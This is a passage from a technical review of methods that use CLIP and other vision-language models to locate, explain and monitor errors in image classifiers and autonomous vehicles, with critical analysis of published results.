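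| Damaged part | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| Residual block 3 | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| Residual block 3, treated as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

The method attributed 91% of the errors to the encoder when there was damage throughout the encoder, and 98% to the head when the head was damaged. These are good results, but the faults were severe. The damaged networks misclassified almost the entire test set, while the original network failed on about one image in 30. The test with the head is also fairly easy, because damage to the head leaves the embeddings unchanged, so CLIP can classify them as well as before.

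The method did much worse on residual block 3. It attributed 72% of the errors to the head even though this block belongs to the encoder, which Hu and colleagues call surprising. When they moved the dividing line so that block 3 counted as part of the head, the share attributed to the head rose to 90%. The shift is in the right direction, and they suggest that trying several dividing lines could eventually narrow a fault down to particular layers, but they leave this to future work.

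The failure may stem from the method's design. The head computes class scores as a linear function of the embedding. The map followed by CLIP's caption comparison also amounts to a linear classifier, because the length of the mapped embedding affects all classes equally and doesn't change which one scores highest. The method therefore compares two linear classifiers on the same embedding, and a head error means that CLIP's classifier was right and the network's own head was wrong.

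Damage to block 3 may have left enough information in the embedding to identify the class, but in a form the existing head could no longer use. Retraining the head might then be enough to fix the error, even though "head error" would be the wrong location for the damage. An engineer choosing between retraining the head and retraining the encoder may find it more useful to know where a repair could work than where the damage was.

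### When the map is at fault

The method assumes that the map is accurate, but an R² of 0.786 leaves about 21% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings unexplained. The target network's embedding may lack some of that information, which is a real limitation of the encoder, and may hold some in a form that an affine map can't extract. If CLIP misclassifies the mapped embedding for either reason, the method counts it as an encoder error.

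The damage test gives evidence that this happens. The method found 61 encoder errors in the original network and 101 after the head was damaged, although the encoder was the same. If the map was also the same, then CLIP misclassified the mapped embeddings of at least 40 images that the original head had classified correctly, so the encoder had clearly kept enough information about them. Forty is less than 1% of the images that the original network got right, but the rate could be much higher among the difficult images that it got wrong. Some of the 61 encoder errors are therefore probably errors of the map.

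The two papers interpret the same pattern differently. In 2024, Mangal and colleagues described an image of a ship that CLIP classified correctly from its own embedding but as a frog from the mapped one. They presented this as evidence that the map doesn't align the two spaces faithfully. A year later, Hu and colleagues gave the same kind of ship-to-frog error as an example of an encoder error. Either interpretation could be right, and the method can't distinguish them.

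To check whether the encoder has kept the information needed to classify an image, an engineer could use labelled images to train several new heads directly on the target network's embeddings. If these heads usually classify the image correctly, the encoder has kept that information, regardless of how CLIP classifies the mapped embedding.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the map. They consider its R² high and cite the damage test as evidence that the method is useful, "although not perfect". They expect the map to work best when the two embeddings have a similar number of values, as they do here with 512 each, and they suggest trying other kinds of map.

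### CLIP as the reference

The choice of CLIP also limits the method. It can't assess images that CLIP misclassifies, and these may include the cases an engineer most wants to understand. It also works only for image changes that CLIP can handle, and the version tested can't handle changes in brightness. Hu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest trying other VLMs.

RIVAL10 is a favourable test for CLIP as a reference because it consists of everyday objects, and CLIP classifies 98.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.7% for the ResNet18. On chest X-rays, ordinary CLIP would probably be a worse reference than VLMs like those in LADDER, which were trained on medical images.

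The method also depends on people to list the relevant concepts, and their list may be wrong or incomplete. Hu and colleagues reply that their list came from careful annotations in an earlier study, and that a VLM could propose concepts in future. This weakness affects only the heatmaps and not the counts of 61 and 84, because locating an error requires only the names of the ten classes.

The experiment covers only one network and one dataset. Hu and colleagues say that nothing in the method is specific to ResNet18, but they don't claim that the numbers would carry over to other networks or datasets. Mavridou and colleagues plan to include the method in a set of tools for safety-critical systems such as aircraft, but they report no further test of whether it locates errors correctly.

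### Removing a concept to see whether it matters

A heatmap can show that wheels are strongly present in an embedding, but the head may still ignore them. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, test this by removing concepts from the embedding:

1. The affine map takes the embedding into CLIP's space.
2. An algorithm changes the embedding so that the chosen concept has a strength of zero. One version makes the smallest change that also leaves the strengths of all other listed concepts as they were.
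3. Another affine map, trained in the opposite direction, takes the result back to the target network's space.
4. The head classifies it again. If the prediction changes, the network needed the concept.

They look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction, and for the smallest sets that preserve it when every other listed concept is removed. For some correctly classified ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. This suggests that the head can recognise a ship from its surroundings, which an engineer might want to correct even though the predictions were right.

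The experiments used ResNet18, VGG19 (an older and larger network) and CLIP itself, on RIVAL10 and on satellite images. The concepts came from a list of words common in image captions, so no expert had to choose them. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered every image of a given kind, such as correctly classified cats. Some explanations were strange, such as "fairy", which was among the leading explanations for why CLIP recognised satellite images of annual crops.

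VGG19 had the most implausible explanations, but Canizales and colleagues warn that these may come from the map rather than the network. To check the maps, they trained small linear detectors for concepts on each network's own embeddings, then compared a detector's score before and after an embedding was mapped to CLIP's space and back. On one set of images, the score for "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65 with ResNet18, but from 0.99 to 0.44 with VGG19. VGG19's embeddings have 4,096 values, which the map has to compress into 512. An engineer should therefore run such a check for each new target network before relying on the map.

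The check also showed that removal is incomplete. After the algorithm removed "horns" in CLIP's space and the map returned the embedding to ResNet18's space, the detector's score was still 0.42. If a prediction doesn't change after a concept is removed, the head may not use that concept, or enough of it may remain for the head to use.

### Other ways of using CLIP's space

TEXTER, the method in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), uses the same kind of affine map, but applies it only to the features that matter most for a particular prediction. A language model and a VLM propose descriptions of these features for each image, so the method doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. CLIP's cosine similarity measures how well each description fits. Errors in the map can still distort the result.

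Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, work with individual neurons instead of the learned map. For each neuron, their method collects the images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the part responsible. CLIP embeds these crops, and the average of these embeddings is the neuron's position in CLIP's space. In their ImageNet experiments, 30 crops per neuron were enough for a stable average. An engineer can then type a phrase and find the neurons that respond to what it describes. The method also estimates how much each neuron contributed to a given prediction.

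A vision-language model can trace a wrong prediction to specific neurons, which is much more precise than identifying whether the error is in the encoder or the head. But a neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and an average of the images that activate it most strongly may not describe any of them well. A neuron that contributed to a wrong prediction also isn't necessarily faulty, since it may have responded correctly to a real feature that later layers used incorrectly. To check whether the neuron is at fault, an engineer would have to change its activation and see whether the prediction improves.

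## Can image-text similarity flag a wrong prediction at runtime?

Hu and colleagues use their semantic heatmaps for monitoring as well as debugging. Computing the heatmap of a single image requires only the target network's embedding, the affine map into CLIP's space and the concept vectors, not the correct label. The monitor checks whether this heatmap is more like those of the network's past successes or its past failures.

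### Comparing a new heatmap with stored ones

In the heatmap of a single image, each cell is 1 if the row's concept is stronger than the column's, and 0 otherwise. Each class has two stored heatmaps that summarise many labelled images, one for images the network correctly assigned to the class and one for images it wrongly assigned to it. The monitor uses the heatmaps for the predicted class because the true class is unknown at runtime.

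In the stored heatmaps, the monitor turns shares of at least 0.6 into 1 and the rest into 0. It then measures the overlap between two heatmaps by intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (cells that are 1 in both) / (cells that are 1 in at least one)

It raises an alarm if the overlap with the failures is larger than the overlap with the successes. Here is an invented example with three concepts, for an image that the network has classified as a truck:

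| Comparison | Correct "truck" predictions | Wrong "truck" predictions | New image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels > metallic | 0.50 → 0 | 0.30 → 0 | 0 |
| Metallic > wheels | 0.50 → 0 | 0.70 → 1 | 1 |
| Wheels > ears | 0.90 → 1 | 0.35 → 0 | 0 |
| Ears > wheels | 0.10 → 0 | 0.65 → 1 | 1 |
| Metallic > ears | 0.95 → 1 | 0.55 → 0 | 1 |
| Ears > metallic | 0.05 → 0 | 0.45 → 0 | 0 |

The IoU is 1/4 with the successes and 2/3 with the failures, so the monitor raises an alarm. An engineer can also see a reason for the alarm: ears were stronger than wheels, as in most wrong "truck" predictions.

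### Results that don't add up

Hu and colleagues built the stored heatmaps from three quarters of the RIVAL10 test set and tested the monitor on the rest. It caught about two thirds of the adversarial images for most types of attack. In their introduction, they report a detection accuracy of about 80% for both adversarial images and ordinary misclassifications.

The detailed results don't support this figure for misclassifications. Overall, the monitor caught 16.3% of them and passed 95.1% of correct outputs. But it caught at least 50% of misclassifications in each of the ten classes, and the overall rate can't be lower than the lowest class's rate. The overall pass rate for correct outputs is also odd, because only one class reached 95.1%, and the rate for horses and similar animals was 7.7%.

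Hu and colleagues attribute the low total to the small number of errors available for building the heatmaps. Having few errors could explain weak results in general, but not a total lower than the result for every class. The totals for adversarial images are close to the class averages, so the total for misclassifications may have been calculated differently, for example with a single pair of heatmaps for all classes, or it may be a mistake.

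The paper gives only rates, but counts estimated from them imply that about nine in ten of the monitor's alarms were false. A quarter of the test set contains about 41 errors and 1,209 correct outputs. Based on the total row, the monitor caught about 7 of those errors and raised about 59 false alarms, a precision of about 10%. If the averages of the ten classes are right instead, it caught about 30 errors and raised about 336 false alarms, a precision of about 8%.

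The class figures are also very uncertain, since each class has only about four errors in the test. For trucks, catching 80% of the errors may mean catching four out of five. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with the network's own confidence, so it's unclear whether the concepts add anything to that much simpler signal.

The monitor can also miss the encoder's errors, because it uses the same embedding as the head. If the encoder gives a truck the embedding of a typical ship, the heatmap will look like that of a correctly classified ship. Errors in the head should be easier to catch, since the embedding still contains the right information.

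### Asking CLIP directly

A simpler monitor would also classify each image with CLIP and raise an alarm whenever CLIP's answer differs from the target network's. Hu and colleagues didn't test this, but their figures allow an estimate of how well it would work.

CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 images that the ResNet18 misclassified, so the two must have disagreed on all 145. They may also have disagreed on some of the other 18, if they gave different wrong answers. A false alarm occurs when the ResNet18 is right and CLIP is wrong. CLIP's accuracy of 98.79% implies about 60 errors, 18 of them on images that the ResNet18 also got wrong, which leaves about 42 false alarms on the whole test set.

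The table scales these numbers to a quarter of the test set. All the counts are estimates from the published rates:

| Monitor | Errors caught, out of 41 | False alarms, out of 1,209 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps, by the total row | 7 | 59 | 10% |
| Heatmaps, by the average of the classes | 30 | 336 | 8% |
| Disagreement with CLIP | At least 36 | 11 | 78% |

Hu and colleagues reject this option because they consider CLIP too computationally heavy to run alongside the network. Their own monitor needs only the affine map and a comparison with 18 concept vectors. CLIP's image encoder takes roughly ten times as much computation as a ResNet18, which may be too much for a small drone but not for a hospital server.

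A more basic objection to the CLIP monitor is that CLIP is the better classifier on RIVAL10. An engineer who has the compute to run it could use it instead of the ResNet18 and cut the errors from 163 to about 60. A monitor is more useful for tasks where no better classifier is available, but CLIP's disagreement may be a much weaker sign of an error there.

### A second classifier tied to the right features

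Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024), in *DECIDER*, also look for disagreement, but they train a second classifier for the purpose. It is supposed to use features that matter for the task, such as a bird's beak, and to ignore misleading ones, such as the water behind it. They build it as follows:

1. GPT-3 lists visual attributes of each class, such as "whiskers" and "pointy ears" for cats.
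2. The second classifier takes the output of an early layer of the target network and processes it with its own version of the remaining layers. Its last layer produces an embedding in CLIP's space.
3. The score for each class is the average or the maximum of the cosine similarities between this embedding and CLIP's embeddings of the attributes.
4. Training uses the ordinary class labels and gives extra weight to images that the second classifier gets wrong.

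CLIP's image encoder isn't needed at runtime, because the second classifier produces the image embedding itself. Runtime compute is roughly that of running the target network twice.

The attributes don't rule out shortcuts. If most water birds in the training data appear on water, the second classifier could learn to produce an embedding close to "webbed feet" whenever it detects water. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the attributes help.

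The disagreement between the two classifiers is the cross-entropy of their outputs:

disagreement = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

where p(c) is the target network's probability for class c and q(c) is the second classifier's. Suppose the target network gives "land bird" 0.9 and "water bird" 0.1. If the second classifier agrees exactly, the disagreement is 0.33. If it gives 0.2 and 0.8, the disagreement is 1.47. The monitor raises an alarm above a threshold, which the researchers set so that the share of validation images without an alarm matches the network's accuracy.

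DECIDER's score is a cross-entropy, which is the target network's own entropy plus a term for how far the two outputs differ. The score therefore isn't zero even when the outputs agree perfectly. Entropy was already used as a monitor before DECIDER, which adds the second term.

The researchers tested DECIDER on several kinds of failure. Waterbirds and CelebA contain shortcuts, and the cats-and-dogs training set has over three times as many dogs as cats. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and a second version has corrupted images. The target networks were a ResNet-50 for CelebA and ResNet-18s for the rest. The table also gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if the alarms match the failures perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

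| Dataset | Best older score: recall / false alarm rate | MCC | DECIDER: recall / false alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 49% / 20% | 0.28 | 61% / 14% | 0.46 |
| CelebA | 43% / 4% | 0.37 | 54% / 3% | 0.49 |
| Cats and dogs | 43% / 8% | 0.34 | 58% / 4% | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69% / 19% | 0.51 | 79% / 25% | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 78% / 38% | 0.38 | 84% / 45% | 0.40 |

On the first three datasets, DECIDER caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms. On CIFAR-100, it caught more errors mostly by raising more false alarms, which an engineer could also do by moving the threshold of an older score. DECIDER therefore seems to help mainly when the training data are unbalanced or contain a shortcut.

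On Waterbirds, where the network was wrong about 25% of the time, these rates imply a precision of about 59%, compared with 45% for entropy. That is useful, but DECIDER still missed 39% of the errors.

The table uses whichever version of DECIDER, average or maximum, had the higher MCC on each dataset. An engineer has to choose one beforehand, and the choice can matter a lot. On CelebA, the maximum had an MCC of only 0.37, about the same as the best older score. The attributes matter too, since removing five randomly chosen attributes from each class on Waterbirds lowered the MCC from 0.45 to 0.33.

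DECIDER worked best when the second classifier started from an early layer of the target network. With a vision transformer on Waterbirds, the MCC was 0.42 when the classifier started from the first layer and 0.30 when it started from the ninth. Subramanyam and colleagues take this as a sign that early layers carry less of the network's bias. The heatmap monitor instead uses the final embedding, which may no longer contain the information needed to detect an error.

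### When disagreement with CLIP fails

In its appendix, *DECIDER* tests the simpler approach, with CLIP in place of the second classifier. The MCC was −0.01 when CLIP used class names and 0.02 when it used the attributes, compared with 0.46 for DECIDER. CLIP's disagreement with the target network therefore had almost no correlation with that network's errors. The test probably used Waterbirds, since 0.46 matches DECIDER's result on that dataset.

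This is the opposite of the estimate for RIVAL10. Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that CLIP relates images to attributes very differently from the target network. A simpler explanation is that CLIP may be poor at telling water birds from land birds, so many disagreements would be CLIP's errors. RIVAL10 has classes such as truck and frog, which CLIP almost always gets right. Before using CLIP as a monitor, an engineer should therefore measure its accuracy on the same task, including on images that the target network gets wrong.

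The second classifier doesn't have to be highly accurate, though. For a network trained on photographs and tested on clip art, DECIDER's second classifier was 30% accurate, compared with 33% for the target network. DECIDER still caught 84% of the target network's errors, while the best older score caught 68%. The second classifier is useful because it makes different errors from the target network. That may also be why DECIDER beat a monitor based on disagreement among five copies of the target network. The copies had different random starting points but the same training data, so they probably learned the same shortcuts.

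DECIDER can also suggest a reason for an alarm. It adjusts the weights of the attributes until the second classifier's output matches the target network's, then lists the attributes whose weights it had to lower. For a cat classified as a dog, these included "thin whiskers", which suggests that the target network had neglected the whiskers. The only evidence for these explanations is a set of examples. Lowering the weight of whiskers makes the second classifier answer "dog" too, but the target network may have reached that answer for another reason.

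### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many more methods use CLIP to detect unfamiliar inputs, a task called out-of-distribution detection. An unfamiliar input is usually an image from a class the network doesn't have. If the only classes are "truck" and "cat", for instance, the method should detect that a teapot is neither.

Maximum concept matching, a method from 2022, compares the image with a caption for each known class. It turns the similarities into probabilities with a softmax and uses the highest one as its score:

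score = max over k of exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here s_k is the cosine similarity between the image and the caption for class k. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. If the score is below a threshold, the monitor flags the image as unfamiliar.

The softmax has a weakness, which is that it depends only on the differences between similarities. An image that fits all the captions badly can still get a high score if it fits one of them slightly less badly. NegLabel, from 2024, therefore adds thousands of "negative labels", words unlike any of the known classes, and measures how much of the probability stays with the known classes. Here is an invented example with one negative label and τ = 0.01:

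| | Photo of a truck | Photo of a teapot |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "truck" | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Similarity to "cat" | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Similarity to "kettle" (negative label) | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Score from maximum concept matching | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Score from NegLabel | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

Both methods treat a caption's embedding as if it were a typical image of the class. In *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this can't be optimal because of the modality gap. They prove that the best vector for representing a class is a weighted combination of image embeddings. If part of a caption's embedding lies outside the space that the image embeddings span, no such combination can match it.

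The proof may not apply to large datasets, however. Thousands of photographs could easily span all 512 dimensions of CLIP's space, and the guaranteed minimum gap would then be zero. The experiments are better evidence than the proof that captions are poor substitutes for images.

The method starts with the captions and corrects them during use. If an incoming image's NegLabel score is at least 0.95, which indicates high confidence that the image is familiar, the method adjusts the vectors of the known classes to fit it. If the score is 0.05 or less, it adjusts the negative vectors. It makes no adjustment for scores in between.

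The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Familiar images are those that belong to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. In the first column of results, all the methods used the same version of CLIP, and the figures are averages over four collections of images of plants and animals, scenes and textures. The second column covers unfamiliar classes that closely resemble ImageNet's.

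| Method | Unfamiliar images missed | Look-alikes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum concept matching (2022) | 43.9% | 79.0% |
| NegLabel (2024) | 25.4% | 69.5% |
| AdaNeg with NegLabel (2024) | 18.9% | 67.5% |
| Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) | 12.8% | 52.9% |

Progress has been fast, but the best method still misses more than half of the look-alikes. Look-alikes are likely to be the harder cases in practice, since a person would also notice a teapot among trucks more easily than an unusual kind of truck.

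The method from 2026 also needs a stream of images to learn from. Benchmarks supply plenty of unfamiliar images, but a factory camera might capture only one a month. The method would then have little opportunity to adjust its negative vectors, and an early mistake could push them in the wrong direction.

Other recent work improves the captions and labels. LAPT (2025) trains the captions instead of writing them by hand. On its own, it misses 23.4% of the unfamiliar images in the first column, but Hu, Peng and colleagues used its captions to reduce their own figure to 10.2%. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) selects better negative labels and misses 22.3%. A generative VLM can also help, though the gain may be small. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses one in a multi-round conversation, and in one test with ImageNet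 classes it lowered the share of missed images by 0.58 percentage points compared with an earlier method.

### Keeping more than the highest score

Keeping only the highest similarity score discards a lot of information. Two X-rays may match "normal chest X-ray" equally well but differ in how well they match every other description. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) keeps all of these similarities and computes them at several layers of the image encoder instead of only the last. It also adds 32 numbers that summarise the image embeddings.

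From familiar images, they then learn the average of all these values, μ, and how the values vary together, Σ. The score for a new image with values h is its squared Mahalanobis distance:

distance² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

This distance is large if the image has an unusual combination of values, even if each value is normal on its own. For example, if two similarities nearly always rise together, an image with one high and the other low will have a large distance. The method needs familiar images to learn from, but no labels or examples of unfamiliar images.

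On microscope images of tissue from unfamiliar sources, the method reached an AUC of 0.875 with UniMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, far better than methods based on a confidence score. With BioMedCLIP, another medical version, the same distance worked better when computed from the image embeddings alone. Comparing images with text therefore doesn't always help, even with embeddings from a VLM.

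### An unfamiliar input isn't always a wrong output

If an image belongs to a class that the network can't predict, the network's prediction is always wrong. But an image can also be unfamiliar because of its style, the camera or the patient, and the network may still classify it correctly. In the DECIDER experiments, a network trained on photographs correctly classified 33% of clip art, 31% of paintings and 20% of sketches. A perfect detector of unfamiliar styles would have flagged all of these correct predictions.

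DECIDER is meant to detect errors, but it doesn't avoid this problem entirely. When the researchers trained a network on sketches and tested it on photographs, DECIDER flagged 98.5% of the errors but also 88.5% of the correct outputs, so a user would have learned little from the flags except that the images weren't sketches.

A network can also make errors on familiar images. All 163 of the ResNet18's errors on RIVAL10 were on images from the same source as its training data, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have caught none of them.

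CLIP-based detectors are also limited when the target network is a separate model, because their score depends only on the image and the list of classes. The score would be the same however accurate the network is. Such a detector can warn that an image lies outside the network's task, but catching errors within the task requires a signal that involves the network's own output.

### Checking a requirement over time

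Some failures are visible only in a sequence of images. A rover that is still on its path may be making good progress or may be stuck. SemaLens Monitor, which Mavridou and colleagues propose, checks a sequence against a written requirement. Their example is that a rover on a designated path must keep moving and reach a traffic cone. The process has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the requirement in a restricted form of English with a precise meaning. If the original is ambiguous, it offers several versions, and the user narrows them down by accepting or rejecting example scenarios.
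2. A tool such as NASA's FRET translates the chosen version into temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic.
3. Software converts the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.
4. For each image, CLIP determines whether "on path" and "cone encounter" are true, and the automaton moves accordingly.

In simplified form, the requirement is

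always (on path ⇒ eventually cone encounter)

An automaton for this formula needs only two states, "fulfilled" and "pending". An image that shows the path but no cone moves it to "pending", where it stays until an image shows the cone. In the published example, the monitor returns "true" from the third image onward.

The word "eventually" limits what this monitor can detect. Until the run ends, a stuck rover could still reach the cone, so the monitor can report only that it hasn't done so yet. To get an alarm in time, an engineer would have to add a deadline, such as two minutes. The automaton also depends entirely on CLIP's output, so if CLIP wrongly detects the cone in a single image, the automaton moves to "fulfilled".

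Mavridou and colleagues don't specify which similarity measure their cut-off of 0.4 applies to, and cite only the original CLIP paper. Cosine similarity is the usual choice, but 0.4 would be unusually high for it, since Csurka and colleagues counted a sentence as fitting above 0.25. If the cut-off does refer to cosine similarity, the monitor might never detect the cone.

The 0.4 may instead be a probability from a softmax over several captions, in which case it would depend on the competing captions. With two captions and a temperature of 0.01, a caption passes 0.4 as long as its cosine similarity is no more than 0.004 below the other's. The cone could therefore count as present because the alternative fits even worse. Anyone reusing the monitor would first have to establish what the 0.4 measures, then choose a new cut-off using labelled images.

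Mavridou and colleagues present SemaLens Monitor as a research idea, with one example and no evaluation, so its recall and false alarm rate are unknown. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests a related monitor that uses reference images instead of captions. The monitor treats a statement such as "the gripper is holding the object" as true if the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of a reference image. Comparing images only with images avoids the modality gap.

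One version of the monitor sets the cut-off at the distance that gives the best F1 score on labelled runs, and another aims for a guaranteed recall. On five recordings of real robot arms, the monitor averaged an F1 score of 0.81 for recognising the phases of a task, compared with 0.39 for Qwen2-VL-2B, a generative VLM. Qwen2-VL-2B is very small and far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a current VLM could do.

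The monitor also identified the correct order of the phases in four of the five recordings. It failed on the one where the encoder's embeddings of the phases were most similar. Reference images also take more work, since an engineer needs at least one for every condition, while a caption takes only a few seconds to write.

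## Can a vision-language model watch a car or a robot while it acts?

A similarity score can show that a camera image contains a stop sign, but not whether the sign stands at the roadside or is part of a billboard. Telling the two apart takes some knowledge of road scenes, so researchers have tried generative VLMs as runtime monitors. *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues, 2025) defines a semantic anomaly as a scene in which two objects have a relationship that doesn't belong on a road, even if both objects are familiar. For example, traffic lights and trucks are both common, but a truck carrying traffic lights is not, and a self-driving car might stop for the lights.

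A second reason is that the failure may be in the system's behaviour rather than in any single prediction. A car should brake hard for a child on the road but not for a mural of a child. A robot can recognise a chair correctly and still push it the wrong way. To catch such failures, a monitor has to compare several seconds of movement with what the situation required.

### An observer beside the driving software

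In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) propose running a VLM alongside a car's driving software. Once or twice a second, the VLM receives recent camera frames and answers "Normal" or "Anomaly". It doesn't steer or brake, but a confident "Anomaly" hands control to a fail-safe system. They argue that half a second per check is fast enough because semantic anomalies develop over seconds.

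The VLM is Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which Nvidia built by training Qwen2.5-VL further on robotics data. Without optimisation, it took about 25 seconds per frame on a powerful desktop graphics card. The researchers reduced this to about half a second with more efficient code for the attention layers, very short answers and, in some versions, quantisation, which stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory for the weights to about a quarter, which matters in a car.

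They tested three versions on clips from practice material for the UK's hazard perception test, which learner drivers have to pass. Each check covered five frames from five seconds of video. The false alarm rates follow from the published counts:

| Version | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 77.3% | 46.7% | 37.8% | 0.485 s |
| 8-bit (INT8) | 75.8% | 45.0% | 38.2% | 0.787 s |
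| 4-bit (NF4) | 10.6% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 0.436 s |

The 4-bit version flagged hazardous and normal windows at almost the same rate, so its alarms carried practically no information. It was also only a twentieth of a second faster than the 16-bit version. Runwal and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it on video. Because 73% of the windows were normal, answering "Normal" every time would have been 73% accurate. The 4-bit version rarely raised an alarm, which gave it the highest accuracy of the three, at 68.7%.

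The 16-bit version did detect hazards but also flagged nearly half of the normal windows, which would mean hundreds of false alarms an hour if ordinary driving resembled these clips. The researchers suggest requiring several alarms in a row before the fail-safe takes over. This would help less if the same harmless parked van caused a false alarm in every window.

For still images, the reported precision is much better, at 82.8% with the 4-bit version. But 79% of those images showed road damage, the anomaly to be detected, so flagging every image would have given a precision of 79%. The VLM flagged 47.0% of the damaged roads (its recall) and 38% of the undamaged ones. Detecting cracks and potholes also requires little of the knowledge needed to recognize a semantic anomaly.

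The researchers set safety targets of at least 80% precision and 90% recall. They report meeting the precision target and missing the recall target by 13 percentage points, but the precision figure comes from still images and the recall figure from video. On video, precision was less than half its target. They say the observer must not be a car's only safety layer until it reaches the recall target.

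### Asking about a scene layer by layer

Cosmos-Reason1-7B had to answer at once. Brusnicki and colleagues found that a VLM detects more anomalies if it first describes the scene. Their method, SAVANT, uses five queries per image. Four of them ask for a description of one layer each:

- the street, including its surface and lane markings
- infrastructure, such as signs and signals
- movable objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians
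- the environment, meaning weather, light and visibility

The fifth query contains the image again, with the four descriptions, and prompts the model to check for inconsistencies within a layer or between layers. In the example of the traffic lights on a truck, the infrastructure description should include the lights and the movable objects description should include the truck, which makes the odd combination easier to find.

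The test images came from CODA, a collection of unusual scenes that real cars recorded. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The false alarm rates follow from the published recall and precision, since half of the test images were anomalous:

| Method | Queries | Recall | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct yes-or-no question | 1 | 62% | 16% | 73% |
| One question that lists the four layers | 1 | 94% | 38% | 78% |
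| SAVANT | 5 | 90% | 20% | 85% |
| SAVANT with automatically optimised prompts | 5 | 90% | 13% | 88% |

Listing the layers in the question raised recall the most, but mostly because it made the VLM more likely to call any scene anomalous. The written descriptions then removed most of the extra false alarms with little loss of recall.

Smaller VLMs gained much less. Accuracy rose from 75% to 80% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 55% to 59% for the 7B version, but fell from 50% to 45% for the 3B version. Running five queries is also slow, taking 17.8 seconds per image for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the optimised prompts.

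Brusnicki and colleagues therefore used SAVANT to label training images and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give the verdict directly. Its accuracy rose from 55% to 93.8%, with a recall of 90.8%, and it took 0.08 seconds per image. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85% and GPT-5 reached 83% when asked the question directly.

This comparison favours the fine-tuned model. The definition of an anomaly is partly a convention, especially for the environment layer, where someone must decide how much fog is abnormal. The fine-tuned model learned the convention from thousands of examples, while the others had to infer it from one question. Gemini 2.0 Flash also drafted the labels, including those of the test images, before two people reviewed and corrected them. If the reviewers sometimes accepted a doubtful label, a model could score higher by repeating Gemini's mistakes.

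SAVANT also analyzes one image at a time. A police car crossing the road diagonally may look odd in a single image, but a traffic light that never changes looks normal. Brusnicki and colleagues plan to extend the method to video.

### Comparing what the car did with what the scene required

An unusual scene counts as a failure only if the car handles it badly. For example, a stop sign on a billboard is harmless as long as the car drives on. In *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether the car's action suited the scene. Some of them had also worked on the semantic observer layer.

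The monitor works in two stages. In the first, the VLM Qwen3.8-27B receives 2.5 seconds of video that end before the decisive action and names what the scene requires: continue, slow, stop or wait. Hiding the outcome matters because a VLM that is shown the car stopping might make up a reason for the stop.

In the second stage, the VLM receives a sentence about what the car actually did, such as that it slowed from 45 mph to a complete stop. A fixed rule determines which movements are acceptable:

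| The scene requires | Acceptable movements |
|---|---|
| Continue | Continued, slowed |
| Slow | Continued, slowed |
| Stop | Stopped, waited |
| Wait | Waited |

The monitor raises an alarm if the movement isn't on the list. In the researchers' example, a stop sign appears on a billboard above a motorway. The VLM recognises it as a picture and outputs "continue". The car stops anyway, so the monitor raises an alarm. But the rule is too coarse to catch a car that slows down needlessly for the billboard, or one that fails to slow where it should.

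The baseline was a single-stage monitor in which the same VLM watched the video and gave a verdict directly. Of the 235 test clips, 110 showed inappropriate behaviour:

| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity | Failures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stage | 74.5% | 0.536 | 0.928 | 51 | 9 |
| Two-stage | 83.0% | 0.773 | 0.880 | 25 | 15 |

The two-stage monitor missed half as many failures but raised six more false alarms. Adejumo and colleagues point out that they can't attribute these differences to any one change, because the two-stage monitor also had the description of the car's movement and the explicit rule.

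Almost all the remaining errors come from the first stage. In one analysis, the VLM applied the rule correctly in 180 of 181 cases where its expectation was right. An ordinary program could apply the rule without error, so the second stage hardly needs a VLM.

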